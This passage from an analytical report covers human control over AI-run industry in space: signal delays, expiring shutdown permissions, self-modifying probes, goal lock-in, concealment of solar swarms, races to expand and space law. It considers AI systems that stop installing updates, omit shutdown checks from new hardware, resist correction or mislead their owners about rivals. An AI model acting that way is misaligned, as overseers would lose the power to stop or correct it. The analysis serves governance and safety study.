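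Humans could deliver launches and chips in instalments, checking the AI's conduct each time. This gives the AI a reason to behave only while it is waiting for another delivery, so people who foresee this will hesitate to send the last one. Humans could avoid having a last delivery by making the deal open-ended and keeping an essential factory on Earth, provided the AI could not build one itself.

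People might rely on another powerful AI, one they trusted, to guard their agreement with a misaligned AI. The guard would need its own growing industry in space to keep up. If the two AIs started with equal industry and only the misaligned AI's doubled every year, it would be 1,024 times as large as the guard's after ten years. People would also need to know how to build a superintelligence that stayed loyal while it expanded. If they knew that, they might not have needed to bargain with a misaligned AI in the first place.

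An AI might also bind itself by changing its own goals so that it would never want to break the agreement. Both sides could gain, since a believable promise would remove the human motive for a preventive attack. But people would need to read the AI's goals well enough to confirm the change, and to know that no unchanged copy was running elsewhere.

Without outside enforcement, the deal depends on the AI having little to gain by breaking it. A patient AI without rivals might need only a weak reason to keep its word, such as its reputation among other AIs. The deal would be less secure with an AI that had a particular use for Earth than with one that hardly wanted it.

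## How distance and independence weaken human control

People would depend less on an AI's promises if they could still switch it off. Control here means being able to observe an AI, instruct it, correct it, stop it and cut off its supplies. An AI that moves into space gets farther from people, and it may also stop needing them. Distance and independence weaken different parts of control.

Engineers can still control Voyager 1 even though a radio signal takes almost a day to reach it. When it began sending nonsense in late 2023, they traced the fault to a failed memory chip and moved the software stored on it to other parts of the memory. They waited nearly two days to learn whether each command had worked. But Voyager has no goals of its own and cannot redesign itself, so it follows the instructions it receives.

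An AI that ran its own mines and chip factories on Earth would be near but independent. People could reach its sites, but they could not stop it by refusing to sell it anything. An orbital data centre is near and dependent, since it takes commands through ground stations and gets replacement hardware from Earth. A self-sufficient factory in the asteroid belt would be far away and need neither.

### What each delay leaves to the machine

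Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so better equipment cannot shorten the delays in this table.

| | Low Earth orbit | The Moon | The asteroid belt | Another star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way delay | 2–9 milliseconds | 1.3 seconds | Roughly 15–30 minutes | More than 4 years |
| Observe | Live data, plus radar and telescopes on the ground | Live data, plus pictures from lunar orbit | Data under an hour old, but little detail through telescopes | Reports more than four years old |
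| Instruct | Directly, whenever there is a link | Directly, for slow work | Through plans for hours or days ahead | Through general aims |
| Correct | New software in minutes | New software in minutes, new parts in days | New software within hours, new parts after a year or more | New software after four years, parts perhaps after centuries |
| Stop | By command at the next contact | By command in seconds | By command in under an hour | By command after four years |
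| Cut off supplies | Works within a few years | Works until the industry is self-sufficient | Works until the industry is self-sufficient | Nothing to cut off |

The table assumes that the machine obeys. In low Earth orbit, the signal delay is shorter than on many internet connections, and gaps in contact are a bigger problem than the delay. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), which proposes onboard software to check a satellite AI's decisions, describes an orbital data centre that runs by itself for 86 minutes of each orbit. It argues that operators therefore cannot take the data centre offline for maintenance as they could on the ground. This seems too strong, because a satellite can receive a shutdown order on its next pass, and more ground stations or laser links would shorten the gaps. Between contacts, though, the satellite must deal with an overheating chip by itself.

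The number of satellites could strain human attention more than the gaps do. Besides SpaceX's million satellites, Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). If each satellite reported one unusual fault a month, operators would get about 35,000 reports a day. They would need software, probably AI, to read most of them, so they could control the satellites only as well as they controlled that software.

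An operator on Earth sees events on the Moon 1.3 seconds late, and each command takes another 1.3 seconds to arrive. Soviet drivers steered two Lunokhod rovers this way in the early 1970s, at about walking pace or slower. A digger moving at one metre per second would travel at least 2.6 metres between the moment its camera shows a hole and the moment the order to brake arrives. Machines therefore have to land, catch slipping parts and stop jammed drills without waiting for an operator. People can still decide where to dig and what to build, and can check most plans before the machines carry them out.

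Signals to Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, take about 15 minutes each way when it is closest to Earth and 31 minutes when it is on the far side of the Sun. A machine that had to ask ten questions in a row would wait five to ten hours for answers. The Sun can also interrupt radio contact for days at a time. NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for about two weeks when this happens.

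*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) notes that today's probes mostly wait for instructions. A Mars rover stops or backs away from an unexpected obstacle, and contacts mission control if it meets something new. A rover can safely wait, but a furnace full of molten metal cannot be left for an hour while someone on Earth decides what to do about a blocked valve. People could set targets and limits for an asteroid factory, but its AI would make nearly all the other decisions, and people would learn of a bad one after it had taken effect.

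A probe at another star would have to wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth, even to an urgent question. Hein and Baxter list what the AI on a probe to Alpha Centauri would have to handle alone, including course corrections, repairs, a complicated entry into orbit and the release of smaller probes. It would also have to decide what to give up if equipment failed.

Within the solar system, signal delays are short compared with the time an industry needs to grow. Even an asteroid industry that doubled every month would grow only about 0.1% in an hour. Travel takes much longer, about 15 months to Ceres by the most fuel-efficient direct route. By the time an inspector arrived, an industry that doubled every year would be about 2.4 times as large, and one that doubled every month would be more than 30,000 times as large.

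### Gradual losses and sudden ones

People's ability to observe and instruct the AI would mostly weaken gradually. As the AI expanded farther from Earth, its reports would be older when they arrived, and people's orders would become more general. People would also understand less of what they saw as the AI replaced human designs with its own.

People could still run down a fleet of orbital data centres by refusing to launch replacements. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assumes that these centres need new computing hardware about every four years, within a range of three to five. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes Musk's claim that AI satellites would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". That might be true of a single satellite that nobody intends to repair, but a fleet would still need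 replacements. Most of this leverage could disappear at once when a space industry opened its first chip factory.

Humans can also suddenly lose the ability to correct an AI, at any distance. Software updates reach an asteroid at the speed of light, but they have no effect if the AI there stops installing them. Moravec's bankrupt company loses control differently. Its machines may still be able to receive orders, but no owner is left to give them.

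Engineers could make a machine easier to stop by designing it to run only while it has a current permission from Earth, with each permission expiring after a set time. A permission for a satellite might last an hour, while one for an asteroid factory would have to last through any break in radio contact. If the machine were at another star, people on Earth would learn of a problem more than four years late, and withholding permission would take another four years to have any effect. An industry there that doubled every year would grow about 360-fold in the meantime.

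A factory that builds its own computers would have to build the same check into each new one. The permission therefore protects people only if the AI keeps including the check or cannot leave it out. Once the AI designs all the hardware, people on Earth may not be able to tell whether either condition holds.

### Probes that set their own goals

Hein, a space engineer, and Baxter, a novelist, divide AI probes into four classes:

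| Class | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a mission that people planned before launch, and make spare parts from designs they supplied |
| Philosopher | Plan and run its own research, and possibly build copies of itself |
| Founder | Build on a large scale, from habitats for people to changes across a whole planet |
| Ambassador | Deal with an alien intelligence on humanity's behalf |

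The Explorer is the easiest to control because its makers choose its aims and methods in advance. But Hein and Baxter expect it to do badly in places unlike the ones it trained for. This is a bigger problem far from Earth, where nobody can step in quickly, so its makers have a reason to send something more like a Philosopher.

One possible Philosopher is a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will increase its reward. It could rewrite any part of its code, including the part that adds up the rewards, and Hein and Baxter suggest that it could even set its own goals. They ask, without answering, how anyone could be sure that it would not take harmful actions. A reader of Centauri Dreams thought this freedom made the Philosopher the most dangerous of the four.

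The proof offers some protection because a Gödel machine evaluates each change by its existing goals, so it would not drift at random. But it would preserve a mistaken goal as reliably as a good one. Nobody has built a Gödel machine that could run a spacecraft.

An asteroid industry would need the Founder's ability to build, which is separate from the freedom to choose goals. Ellery similarly argues that the AI in a self-replicating probe must be capable enough to do its job, but that its makers must limit its broader ability to do harm. That is the right aim, though it may be hard to achieve in a machine that must solve problems its makers never imagined.

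Reliability can also conflict with control. Hein and Baxter describe a main probe that does most of the computing for many smaller ones. This could be efficient, but the mission might end if the main probe failed. Spreading the computing across all the probes removes that weakness, but then people no longer have a single computer they could correct or stop.

### Copying errors and faster copies

Even an obedient AI might struggle to keep its distant factories working as planned. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) compares self-replicating machines with living cells. A cell's ribosomes build its proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. If they make too many mistakes, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make working proteins. Above a certain accuracy, the error rate stabilizes instead.

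Machine tools could have the same problem. A slightly inaccurate lathe makes parts for a slightly worse lathe, and this can happen without a single bit of the software changing. In Kowald's toy model, a probe in generation *n* works at a fraction of its original quality:

S(n) = qⁿ

If each copy loses 5% of its function, *q* is 0.95. Copying slows as quality falls and stops at 10%, after 45 generations.

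After 46 doublings, an industry that started at a million tonnes would have about a fifth of Mercury's mass. If every factory made one copy per doubling, the average factory would be 23 copies removed from the original. Kowald's model assumes a 5% loss of quality with each copy, so the average factory would work at about 31% of the original's quality. But the 5% is an invented figure, and Kowald agrees that good enough quality control could prevent the decline. Toolmakers can already make surfaces flatter than the ones they start with by grinding three plates against one another in turn.

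Kowald thinks designers would accept the decline anyway, because accurate copying is slower and people who live for a few centuries or millennia would not care much about distant stars. That reasoning does not apply to an AI that expects to last indefinitely. Copying errors are also more likely to break an industry than to free it from human control. They weaken control mainly if they damage the sensors, limits or reporting equipment before they damage the ability to copy.

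A change that made copying faster would be more worrying. Suppose a fraction *f* of factories has such a change and grows *r* times as fast as the others. The changed factories become as numerous as the rest after *n* ordinary doublings, where

n = log₂(1/f) / (r − 1)

If one factory in a million grows 10% faster than the rest, its descendants take about 200 doublings to become as numerous as the others, far more than the 46 above. If it grows twice as fast, they take only 20. This could happen if ordinary factories send half of their output to Earth and a changed one uses everything to build more factories, which would make it grow about twice as fast, ignoring wear. No machine has to want independence for this to happen, because factories that send away less of their output can build more copies of themselves.

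Selection can continue after growth ends, because factories would still compete for material to replace worn-out machines. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers mutations that make a probe stop recognising its own kind and start using other probes as raw material. These "predators" could outcompete the original probes, or the two populations could rise and fall in cycles.

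Other work suggests that the predators would not destroy all the original probes. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) simulated both kinds of probe across a network of stars and found that large numbers of the originals can survive. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) gives a geometric reason. The original probes spread outwards at top speed, so predators that start later and have to stop to copy themselves cannot overtake them in every direction.

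The same geometry would hinder people who sent loyal machines to recover a lost industry. Pursuers no faster than the escaping machines would never catch those heading for other stars, unless guards were already stationed farther out. Even a radio order sent a year after an intergalactic probe launched at 99% of light speed would need another 99 years to reach it. Pursuers would have a better chance in the asteroid belt, because the escaping machines would eventually run out of asteroids.

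### Whether goals could last for millions of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion about drift in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a broad range of intellectual work at least as well as people. They argued that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals almost perfectly and build institutions that pursued those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

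Their argument starts with digital error correction. A computer can store several copies of a file, compare them regularly and replace any bit that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and the computer compares seven copies annually. An error survives only if at least four copies of the same bit flip in the same year. There are 35 ways to choose four copies out of seven, so the chance is about

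35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴ = 3.5 × 10⁻²³

A one-gigabyte file has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of any lasting error in a billion years. Copies in different places would also protect the file against accidents, although a fault in the program that compares them could damage every copy.

Biological mutation is a poor guide to how often software would change by accident. But whatever goals today's AIs have are spread through the same numbers as their knowledge and skills, so learning something new might change those goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest preserving whole AIs and restarting old copies to check whether later ones still pursue the original goals.

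Error correction can restore a damaged file because the computer can work out what the file used to contain. It cannot determine how an old goal applies to a situation nobody foresaw, or repair a worn sensor that gives the AI a false picture of the world. Restarted copies could help interpret the goal, if the AIs in charge still consulted them. *AGI and Lock-in* is therefore more convincing about what a careful, dominant institution could do than about what would happen to scattered factories competing with one another.

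Stable goals would not restore human control either. If an AI left Earth with goals that people would endorse, copying them accurately would make distance much less dangerous. But accurate copying would also preserve any mistakes in the goals, and an AI that protected its goals well would probably also resist attempts from Earth to correct them.

### A ruler with distant copies

An AI that took control of Earth and then expanded would have to control its own distant machines. *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*, an anonymous post on a question-and-answer site, argues that this might keep it from expanding. In the post's scenario, a superintelligent "Ruler" needs intelligent agents to run its faraway operations. The larger and more distant the operation, the more freedom each agent needs, and any agent clever enough to run a planet might be able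 to build something cleverer than itself. The Ruler also could not be sure that the messages it received were genuine or that its own would arrive.

Even agents with exactly the same goals might come into conflict, because they would see different things and reach different conclusions. Expansion would therefore risk everything the Ruler had for gains that might be millions of years away. The post concludes that by default the Ruler would stay within the region it could watch directly and stop anyone else from leaving.

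The Ruler does have an advantage over people, since it could make its agents less intelligent than itself and check them more thoroughly. Hein and Baxter argue that a weaker AI cannot in general prove that a stronger one is safe. They are writing about alien AIs, but human overseers of a superintelligence would face a similar problem. The Ruler could also copy itself, using the error correction that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. The post is best read as a reason for the Ruler to be cautious, and the author admits that a Ruler that valued something else above security might expand anyway.

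In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) expects that a strategic AI would see uncontrolled copying as a major risk, and so would expand slowly, in ways it could audit. Each probe might produce only two or three more, and the civilisation that launched them would keep the power to shut each one down. It is hard to believe that this power would hold over long distances, since an order to a probe 100 light years away would take a century to arrive.

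If goals are hard to preserve in distant copies, an AI ruler has a reason to stay close to home. That caution would not necessarily be good for people. Earth would be well inside the region the AI could watch, and it might be reluctant to let human settlers go free, as it would be with distant machines. If goals are easy to preserve, the AI can expand without losing control of its copies, but people still have no way to correct them.

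### What people could still see and reach

There are good reasons to doubt that people would lose control early. Every machine in space today left Earth on a rocket, and only a few dozen sites have ever launched anything into orbit. Missile-warning satellites can detect the heat of a large rocket almost anywhere on the planet. Whichever government has the legal authority to inspect a machine can do so far more easily before launch than afterwards.

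The first machines would also be fragile and need replacements from Earth. An AI that controlled only satellites probably could not gain lasting control of Earth.

A large industry would be hard to miss because almost all the energy it used would turn into heat. Ellery notes that a complete Dyson swarm would glow in infrared, most brightly at wavelengths of about 10 to 20 micrometres. Dust around a star can look similar from far away, but people in the solar system would have a much closer view and would know what had been there before.

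At Ceres's distance from the Sun, a dark asteroid absorbs about 177 watts per square metre of the disc it presents to the Sun, and gives off the same amount as heat. This makes it possible to compare factories with asteroids:

| Heat from the industry | Diameter of an asteroid that gives off as much |
|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 2.7 km |
| 1 terawatt | 85 km |
| 20 terawatts, about what humanity uses now | 380 km |

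The asteroid belt has more than a million asteroids at least 1 km across, so a gigawatt factory there might go unnoticed unless someone was looking for it. A new heat source as bright as a 380 km asteroid would be obvious, because only four asteroids are wider than that.

Ellery and Ivliev are less confident that people could detect machines in space. Ellery expects traces of asteroid mining by alien probes to be hard to tell from natural processes, but he is discussing what probes might have left behind, possibly long ago. A working factory would be easier to detect because it constantly gives off heat. Ivliev expects expansion to be quiet, with small probes and little industry at each site. Such an approach could hide a few outposts, but not an industry that used a noticeable share of the Sun's light.

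Seeing an industry is still only one of the five parts of control. A factory's heat shows how much energy it uses, but not who controls it. The warning time could also be short. An industry must double about ten times to grow from one gigawatt to one terawatt, which takes ten years if it doubles every year but ten months if it doubles every month. In the ten-month case, a spacecraft sent to investigate at the start would still be five months from Ceres when the industry reached one terawatt.

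## Who expands first, and what rules could apply

The first large industry in space would probably belong to a government or company that told its AI to build it. These owners would be competing with one another, and one that feared losing might take risks with its own machines that it would otherwise refuse. Others could detect a new industry in the asteroid belt by its heat, but they couldn't tell from the heat who had ordered it.

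### Three stages of competition

One model of this competition has three stages. First, countries, companies and AIs compete for control of Earth by trying to own the most powerful AI or the first self-replicating machines. If nobody wins outright, they compete for the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm. If nobody wins that either, they compete for the galaxy by trying to reach other stars first. An outright win at any stage would let the winner decide what happens afterwards.

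The model's author guesses that the contest on Earth will settle about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30%, which leaves almost nothing for the galaxy. There is a good reason to put the Sun before the stars. Suppose one group sends a probe to Alpha Centauri while its rival builds a swarm at home. With no swarm of its own, the first group might use lasers near Earth to push the probe and, years later, to slow it down. If the rival blocked the second beam, the probe would fly past the star. The rival could then use its swarm to send faster probes to thousands of stars.

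Those probes might permanently decide who controls the stars they reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that whoever reached a star first could probably defend it, for example with a cloud of dust that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. They say nobody has studied the question thoroughly.

### Why a small head start might be enough

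Countries have turned temporary advantages into lasting ones before. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons. In space, a leader could do something similar without fighting anyone or taking what belonged to others. Its factories would already be in space, while its rivals would still have to launch their machines from Earth.

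Starting early is an advantage in capturing the Sun's energy because a swarm of solar collectors stays tiny for most of its construction and then grows enormously. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for taking Mercury apart, the swarm covers 0.1% of the Sun after about five-sixths of the time has passed. If the collectors converted a third of the light they caught at that point, they would supply about 1.3 × 10²³ watts, more than six billion times what humanity uses now.

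The model's author estimates that after four years of growth, the leader's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area, so a rival would need about 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up. If the leader had started with $500 million, the rival would need about $40 billion. After five years, the multiple would be about 150.

A determined government could find $40 billion, which is less than two years of NASA's budget, but the price of catching up would keep rising. An 80-fold increase in four years means doubling about every 7.6 months. At that pace, catching up after eight years would cost $3.2 trillion. If growth slowed to the pace between the fourth and fifth years, doubling about every 13 months, it would cost about $500 billion. These estimates depend on an unpublished calculation, and the $500 million is only an example, which doesn't cover the cost of inventing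 a factory that can copy itself.

A rival that never drew level could still end up with a useful share. If both industries double in time *T* and the leader starts earlier by a time *L*, the leader is always 2^(L/T) times as large, until they run out of sunlight. With a doubling time of 7.6 months:

| Head start | Leader's size compared with its rival's | Leader's share when the sunlight runs out |
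|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 year | 3 times | 75% |
| 4 years | 80 times | 99% |

A leader might lengthen its head start by hiding. It could claim that its collectors only powered an asteroid mine, and turn them edge-on to Earth so that they were almost invisible. It could also work behind the Sun. Telescopes on the ground have trouble seeing objects close to the Sun in the sky, and an asteroid whose orbit is 5% wider than Earth's can stay within about 45 degrees of the Sun for some seven years at a time. The model's author gives concealment only about a 20% chance of working, and then only briefly. Even that may be too optimistic, because a telescope elsewhere in the solar system could see behind the Sun, and a growing industry would soon give off too much heat to pass for a mine.

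The leader could also put its collectors between the Sun and everyone else's. Its rivals might respond by building even closer, until the heat stopped them. A dark panel at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun would reach about 770 °C even if it radiated from both sides, and ordinary solar cells stop working at much lower temperatures. But surrounding the Sun at that distance would take only a hundredth of the area needed at Earth's distance.

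Blocking a rival's sunlight is a weak weapon early on. Solar collectors that cover 1% of the sphere around the Sun take only about 1% of the light from a rival farther out. Enough collectors to ruin the rival would also darken Earth, unless their owner left a gap for it.

### Whether a leader could block launches

A more direct way to keep rivals out would be to fill low Earth orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates the number of fatal hits that a rocket should expect as

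E = nσvT

where *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, *v* is the speed at which the fragments meet it and *T* is the time it spends among them. A rocket crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes, so at present it should expect about one fatal hit in two million launches. Suppose a chain reaction of collisions made orbit 500,000 times as dangerous. The expected number of hits would rise to 0.25, and about 22% of launches would fail. That would be terrible for satellites, which stay in orbit for years, but most rockets would still get through.

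Deliberately launched debris could do more. If every one-millimetre grain destroyed the rocket it hit, roughly 6,000 tonnes of grains would cause one fatal hit per launch on average. But Forethought thinks shielding rockets could make it very hard to stop launches altogether. It also notes that thousands of tonnes of debris would be hard to put into orbit quickly or in secret.

The debris would also stop the leader's own rockets, so creating it would make sense only for a leader whose industry no longer needed deliveries from Earth. Such a leader would already have most of what it was trying to protect.

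### Reasons to doubt a runaway lead

Critics of the model doubt that anyone would get a long head start. A country that could build self-replicating factories in space could presumably also build them on Earth, and its rivals would be racing to do the same. None of them would wait a year to start. A one-month lead would gain the leader little unless industry doubled about every month.

The model's author replies that a country could get the head start by choosing a different strategy. A country that was losing on Earth might put all its resources into space while the stronger countries were busy competing at home. This is possible, but the country would be giving up growth on Earth when it was already behind, and the stronger countries would have the rockets to follow it.

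Somebody might also win on Earth before the Sun mattered. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that energy use on Earth could grow 1,000-fold or more before industry has to leave gives one party plenty of room to pull ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse show how this could happen without any conflict. With steady exponential growth, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. But suppose that growth keeps speeding up, so that each economy's size follows

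E(t) = e^(t²)

and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The ratio between the two economies is then

e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader is about 20 times as large as its rival at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2. If growth on Earth followed this pattern for long, the leader would be the clear favourite before the contest for the Sun began.

The technology is also a long way off. One critic likens the gap between today's companies and the builders of a self-replicating factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. A country would need a research programme larger than Apollo to close that gap quickly, and everybody would notice it. This is a strong objection to the idea of a secret race for the Sun, but a much weaker objection to the idea of an open one.

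Energy might not decide the outcome. The model's author thinks a superintelligence on Earth would probably beat a swarm run by a less capable AI, so a country that neglected AI to build collectors could control the Sun's energy and still lose.

### How rivalry loosens control of AI

Countries already treat space as a place where they may have to fight. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) summarises a survey of 13 countries that are developing ways to disrupt or destroy satellites. American satellites have made close approaches to Chinese ones, and France, Germany, India and Japan have shown interest in "bodyguard" satellites or started programmes to build them. In active conflicts, countries have so far used only non-destructive methods, such as hacking and jamming. The survey counts 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the war between Russia and Ukraine up to March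 2025.

Companies have power here too. When Russian troops used Starlink in Ukraine, the Ukrainian government had to work with SpaceX to shut them out.

Rivalry of this kind gives an owner a reason to supervise its AI less, because supervision takes time and even a small delay adds up. Suppose two industries start at the same size. One doubles every six months with no human approval, while the other takes seven months because people check each new factory. The supervised industry would have 27% of the combined total after five years and 12% after ten. Its owner might start checking only one factory in ten, or let another AI do the checking.

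A machine that depends on orders is also easier to attack. If a factory stopped whenever its permission from Earth expired, an enemy could shut it down by jamming the renewal signal. The owner would be tempted to make the permissions last longer, or to remove them in a crisis, even though they protect people from a disobedient AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the general pattern a race to the bottom. The least careful competitors grow faster and end up with a larger share, and the more careful ones lower their standards to keep up. A misaligned AI could make this worse by exaggerating a competitor's progress, since its owner might have no better source of information about what was happening in the asteroid belt.

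The biggest gap in the three-stage model is that it treats a swarm as belonging to whoever launched it. A government that gave up control of its AI to launch first would own the swarm only in name. If the AI were misaligned, both that government and its rival would have lost.

Rivalry has some benefits for human control. Two countries that distrust each other will watch each other's machines closely, and each has a reason to publicise the other's accidents. If one country's AI escaped, the other might have an independent industry that could resist it, but this would help only if the second country's own AI were still obedient.

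### What space law already covers

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in 1967. More than 110 countries have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. Three articles matter most for an AI industry:

- Under Article II, no country can make space or a celestial body its own by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".
- Under Article VI, countries are responsible for what their companies do in space, and companies need "authorization and continuing supervision" from a government.
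- Under Article VIII, the country that registers a launched object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. Its owner also keeps owning it, and the same goes for objects that somebody constructs on a celestial body.

Countries disagree about whether a company may keep what it mines in space. The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 gives American citizens and companies the right to own, use and sell resources they extract there. It also states that the United States does not claim to own any celestial body. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws.

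The distinction between owning an asteroid and owning what comes out of it makes sense for a small mine, but the owner of a self-replicating industry could dig up the whole asteroid and end up with everything in it without ever claiming the asteroid. The rules on sunlight are even less clear, since neither the treaty nor the American law specifies who may collect it or how much.

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in October 2020, support the American view that mining need not break Article II. They also provide for temporary "safety zones" around operations, to prevent harmful interference. The size of a zone depends on the operation, so the operator of a growing factory could keep asking for a larger one. The Accords are political commitments and are not legally binding. About 60 countries had signed by early 2026, but not Russia or China, which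 have a lunar programme and rules of their own, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*.

None of these texts deals with machines that copy themselves. Article VIII gives a country jurisdiction over objects it has launched, but a factory that other machines built from asteroid rock was never launched. The original owner has a good claim to own the copy, but it is less certain that any country has jurisdiction over it. As long as the copy contains chips from Earth, a lawyer could argue that it includes launched parts. That argument would no longer apply once the industry made its own chips, and an embargo would stop working at the same point.

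The treaty also doesn't define "continuing supervision". Reading a factory's daily reports might count, even if its AI made every decision hours before anyone on Earth heard about it. If a company went bankrupt and left its machines running, as in Moravec's story, its home country would still be responsible for them, but that would not give it a way to stop them. An AI that no longer answered to any company would fit the treaty even less well.

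Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty requires member countries to open their stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other member countries, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. Inspectors could use this right to visit a factory on an asteroid, but not collectors orbiting the Sun, because those are not on a celestial body. A country could also escape inspections by leaving the treaty on a year's notice, and in that year an industry that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold.

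In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC for a licence to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. The FCC manages radio frequencies and reviews plans for limiting debris, but neither task requires it to ask who can stop the AI on board.

In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising space activities that no existing licence clearly covers. Building a self-replicating factory would probably be one of them.

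### Licences for self-replicating industry

A country could start licensing self-replicating industry without a new treaty, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already requires governments to authorise what their companies do in space. A licence might limit how many copies of itself a factory can make, or require the factory to admit foreign inspectors or import its chips.

A company could avoid these rules by moving to a country with easier terms. 80,000 Hours asks whether countries will compete to attract space companies, as some attract shipowners with flags of convenience. To prevent this, every country that could launch a seed factory would have to agree on terms, or the smaller group of countries that make advanced chips would have to refuse to supply unlicensed factories.

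MacAskill and Moorhouse consider international rules including informal norms, a requirement for UN approval and a complete ban on using space resources. UN approval could be very slow. 80,000 Hours describes the UN working group on space resources as slow moving, and its parent committee decides by consensus.

They also suggest rules that take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Such rules are easier to agree on because they restrict nobody today. But 1% is dangerously late. If Earth's economy stayed the same size, the space economy would overtake it in less than seven doublings, which could take seven years or seven months. It would be safer to trigger the rules when somebody first demonstrates a factory that makes most of its own parts, even if the factory is on Earth.

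Inspectors could check a seed factory most easily before launch. Chip-making equipment is heavy and hard to disguise, so they could tell whether a factory was likely to become independent soon. The AI would be much harder to check, because nobody can yet examine a model and be sure it will respect a limit on copies. After launch, other countries could measure the industry's heat to see whether it was growing faster than its licence allowed.

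If a space industry broke the terms of its license, the licensing authorities could cut off its supplies. That punishment works only while the industry still needs those supplies, so licensing would have to start before the first factory became self-sufficient. The system would also have to survive a long period in which cheating became more and more attractive.

### A delay before interstellar launches

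MacAskill and Moorhouse propose requiring a high degree of international consensus for missions beyond the solar system. 80,000 Hours favours a period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible in space, and suggests requiring that uncrewed missions be able to respond to messages from Earth after they leave.

Every country that might build a fast probe would have to agree, but this could still be the easiest of the proposals to negotiate. Nobody is ready to settle another star, so no country would have to give up a current project. 80,000 Hours argues that governments care little about the very distant future and might therefore make generous promises about it to show goodwill. Each year of waiting would shrink the reachable universe by about two ten-billionths, according to the calculation given earlier.

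The rule would need an exception for scientific missions. Five spacecraft are already leaving the solar system, but none can copy itself, and Voyager 1 would take more than 70,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. A treaty could exempt such missions by covering only probes that carry self-replicating machinery.

Until someone has a large swarm, the fastest launches would be hard to hide. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes at least 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, about as much energy as humanity uses in eight hours. A swarm that covered 0.1% of the Sun could supply that in about four millionths of a second. Once someone had such a swarm, everyone else would depend on its owner to keep the agreement, and they might be unable to undo even one violation, because nothing could catch the probe.

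Like a permission that expires, the requirement to answer messages would work only if every new copy of the probe inherited it. The copies would also have to keep obeying people whose messages were years or centuries old.

Giving anyone the power to enforce the delay is also risky. An institution that could stop every launch for centuries could do much else, and people might be unable to remove it. A delay of a few decades that countries had to renew would be less dangerous, but any powerful country could end it.

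### Sharing before anyone knows who will lead

Agreeing to share a prize is easier before anyone knows who will win it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses a deal between the United States and China as its main example. Each country has 10 units of resources now. If one gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, it gets 10,000 units and the other falls to 1. Each has a 50% chance of gaining that advantage, but they can instead agree beforehand to take 5,000 units each.

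Suppose each country values every doubling of its resources equally. A gamble with probability *p* of winning *W* and otherwise getting *L* is then worth the same as a guaranteed amount of

W^p × L^(1−p)

With even odds this comes to 10,000^0.5, or 100 units. Both countries should much prefer the 5,000. As the odds become less even, the stronger country demands more:

| Stronger country's chance of winning | Least it should accept | Least the weaker country should accept |
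|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 |

An equal split remains possible until one country's chance of winning reaches about 92%. Even at 99%, both could gain from some deal, but the weaker country would get less than 9% of the total. Once one country is certain to win, it has no selfish reason to share anything.

Both countries could be quite overconfident and still agree to the deal. If each thought it had a 90% chance of winning, each would insist on at least 3,981 units, and there would still be enough for both. This depends on how they value resources, though. A government that valued 10,000 units twice as much as 5,000 would gain nothing from an equal split if its odds of winning were even, and it would refuse the split if it overestimated those odds at all.

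The example also leaves out the possibility that an AI takes everything. Suppose each country has a 40% chance of winning a race, a misaligned AI has a 20% chance, and a country that loses is left with 1 unit. Racing is then worth about as much to each country as 40 guaranteed units. A slower, supervised programme might halve the total to 5,000 units and cut the AI's chance to 5%. If the countries split that total equally, the programme would be worth about as much to each as 1,700 guaranteed units. These probabilities are invented, but they show why two governments that took the danger from AI seriously might accept much slower growth.

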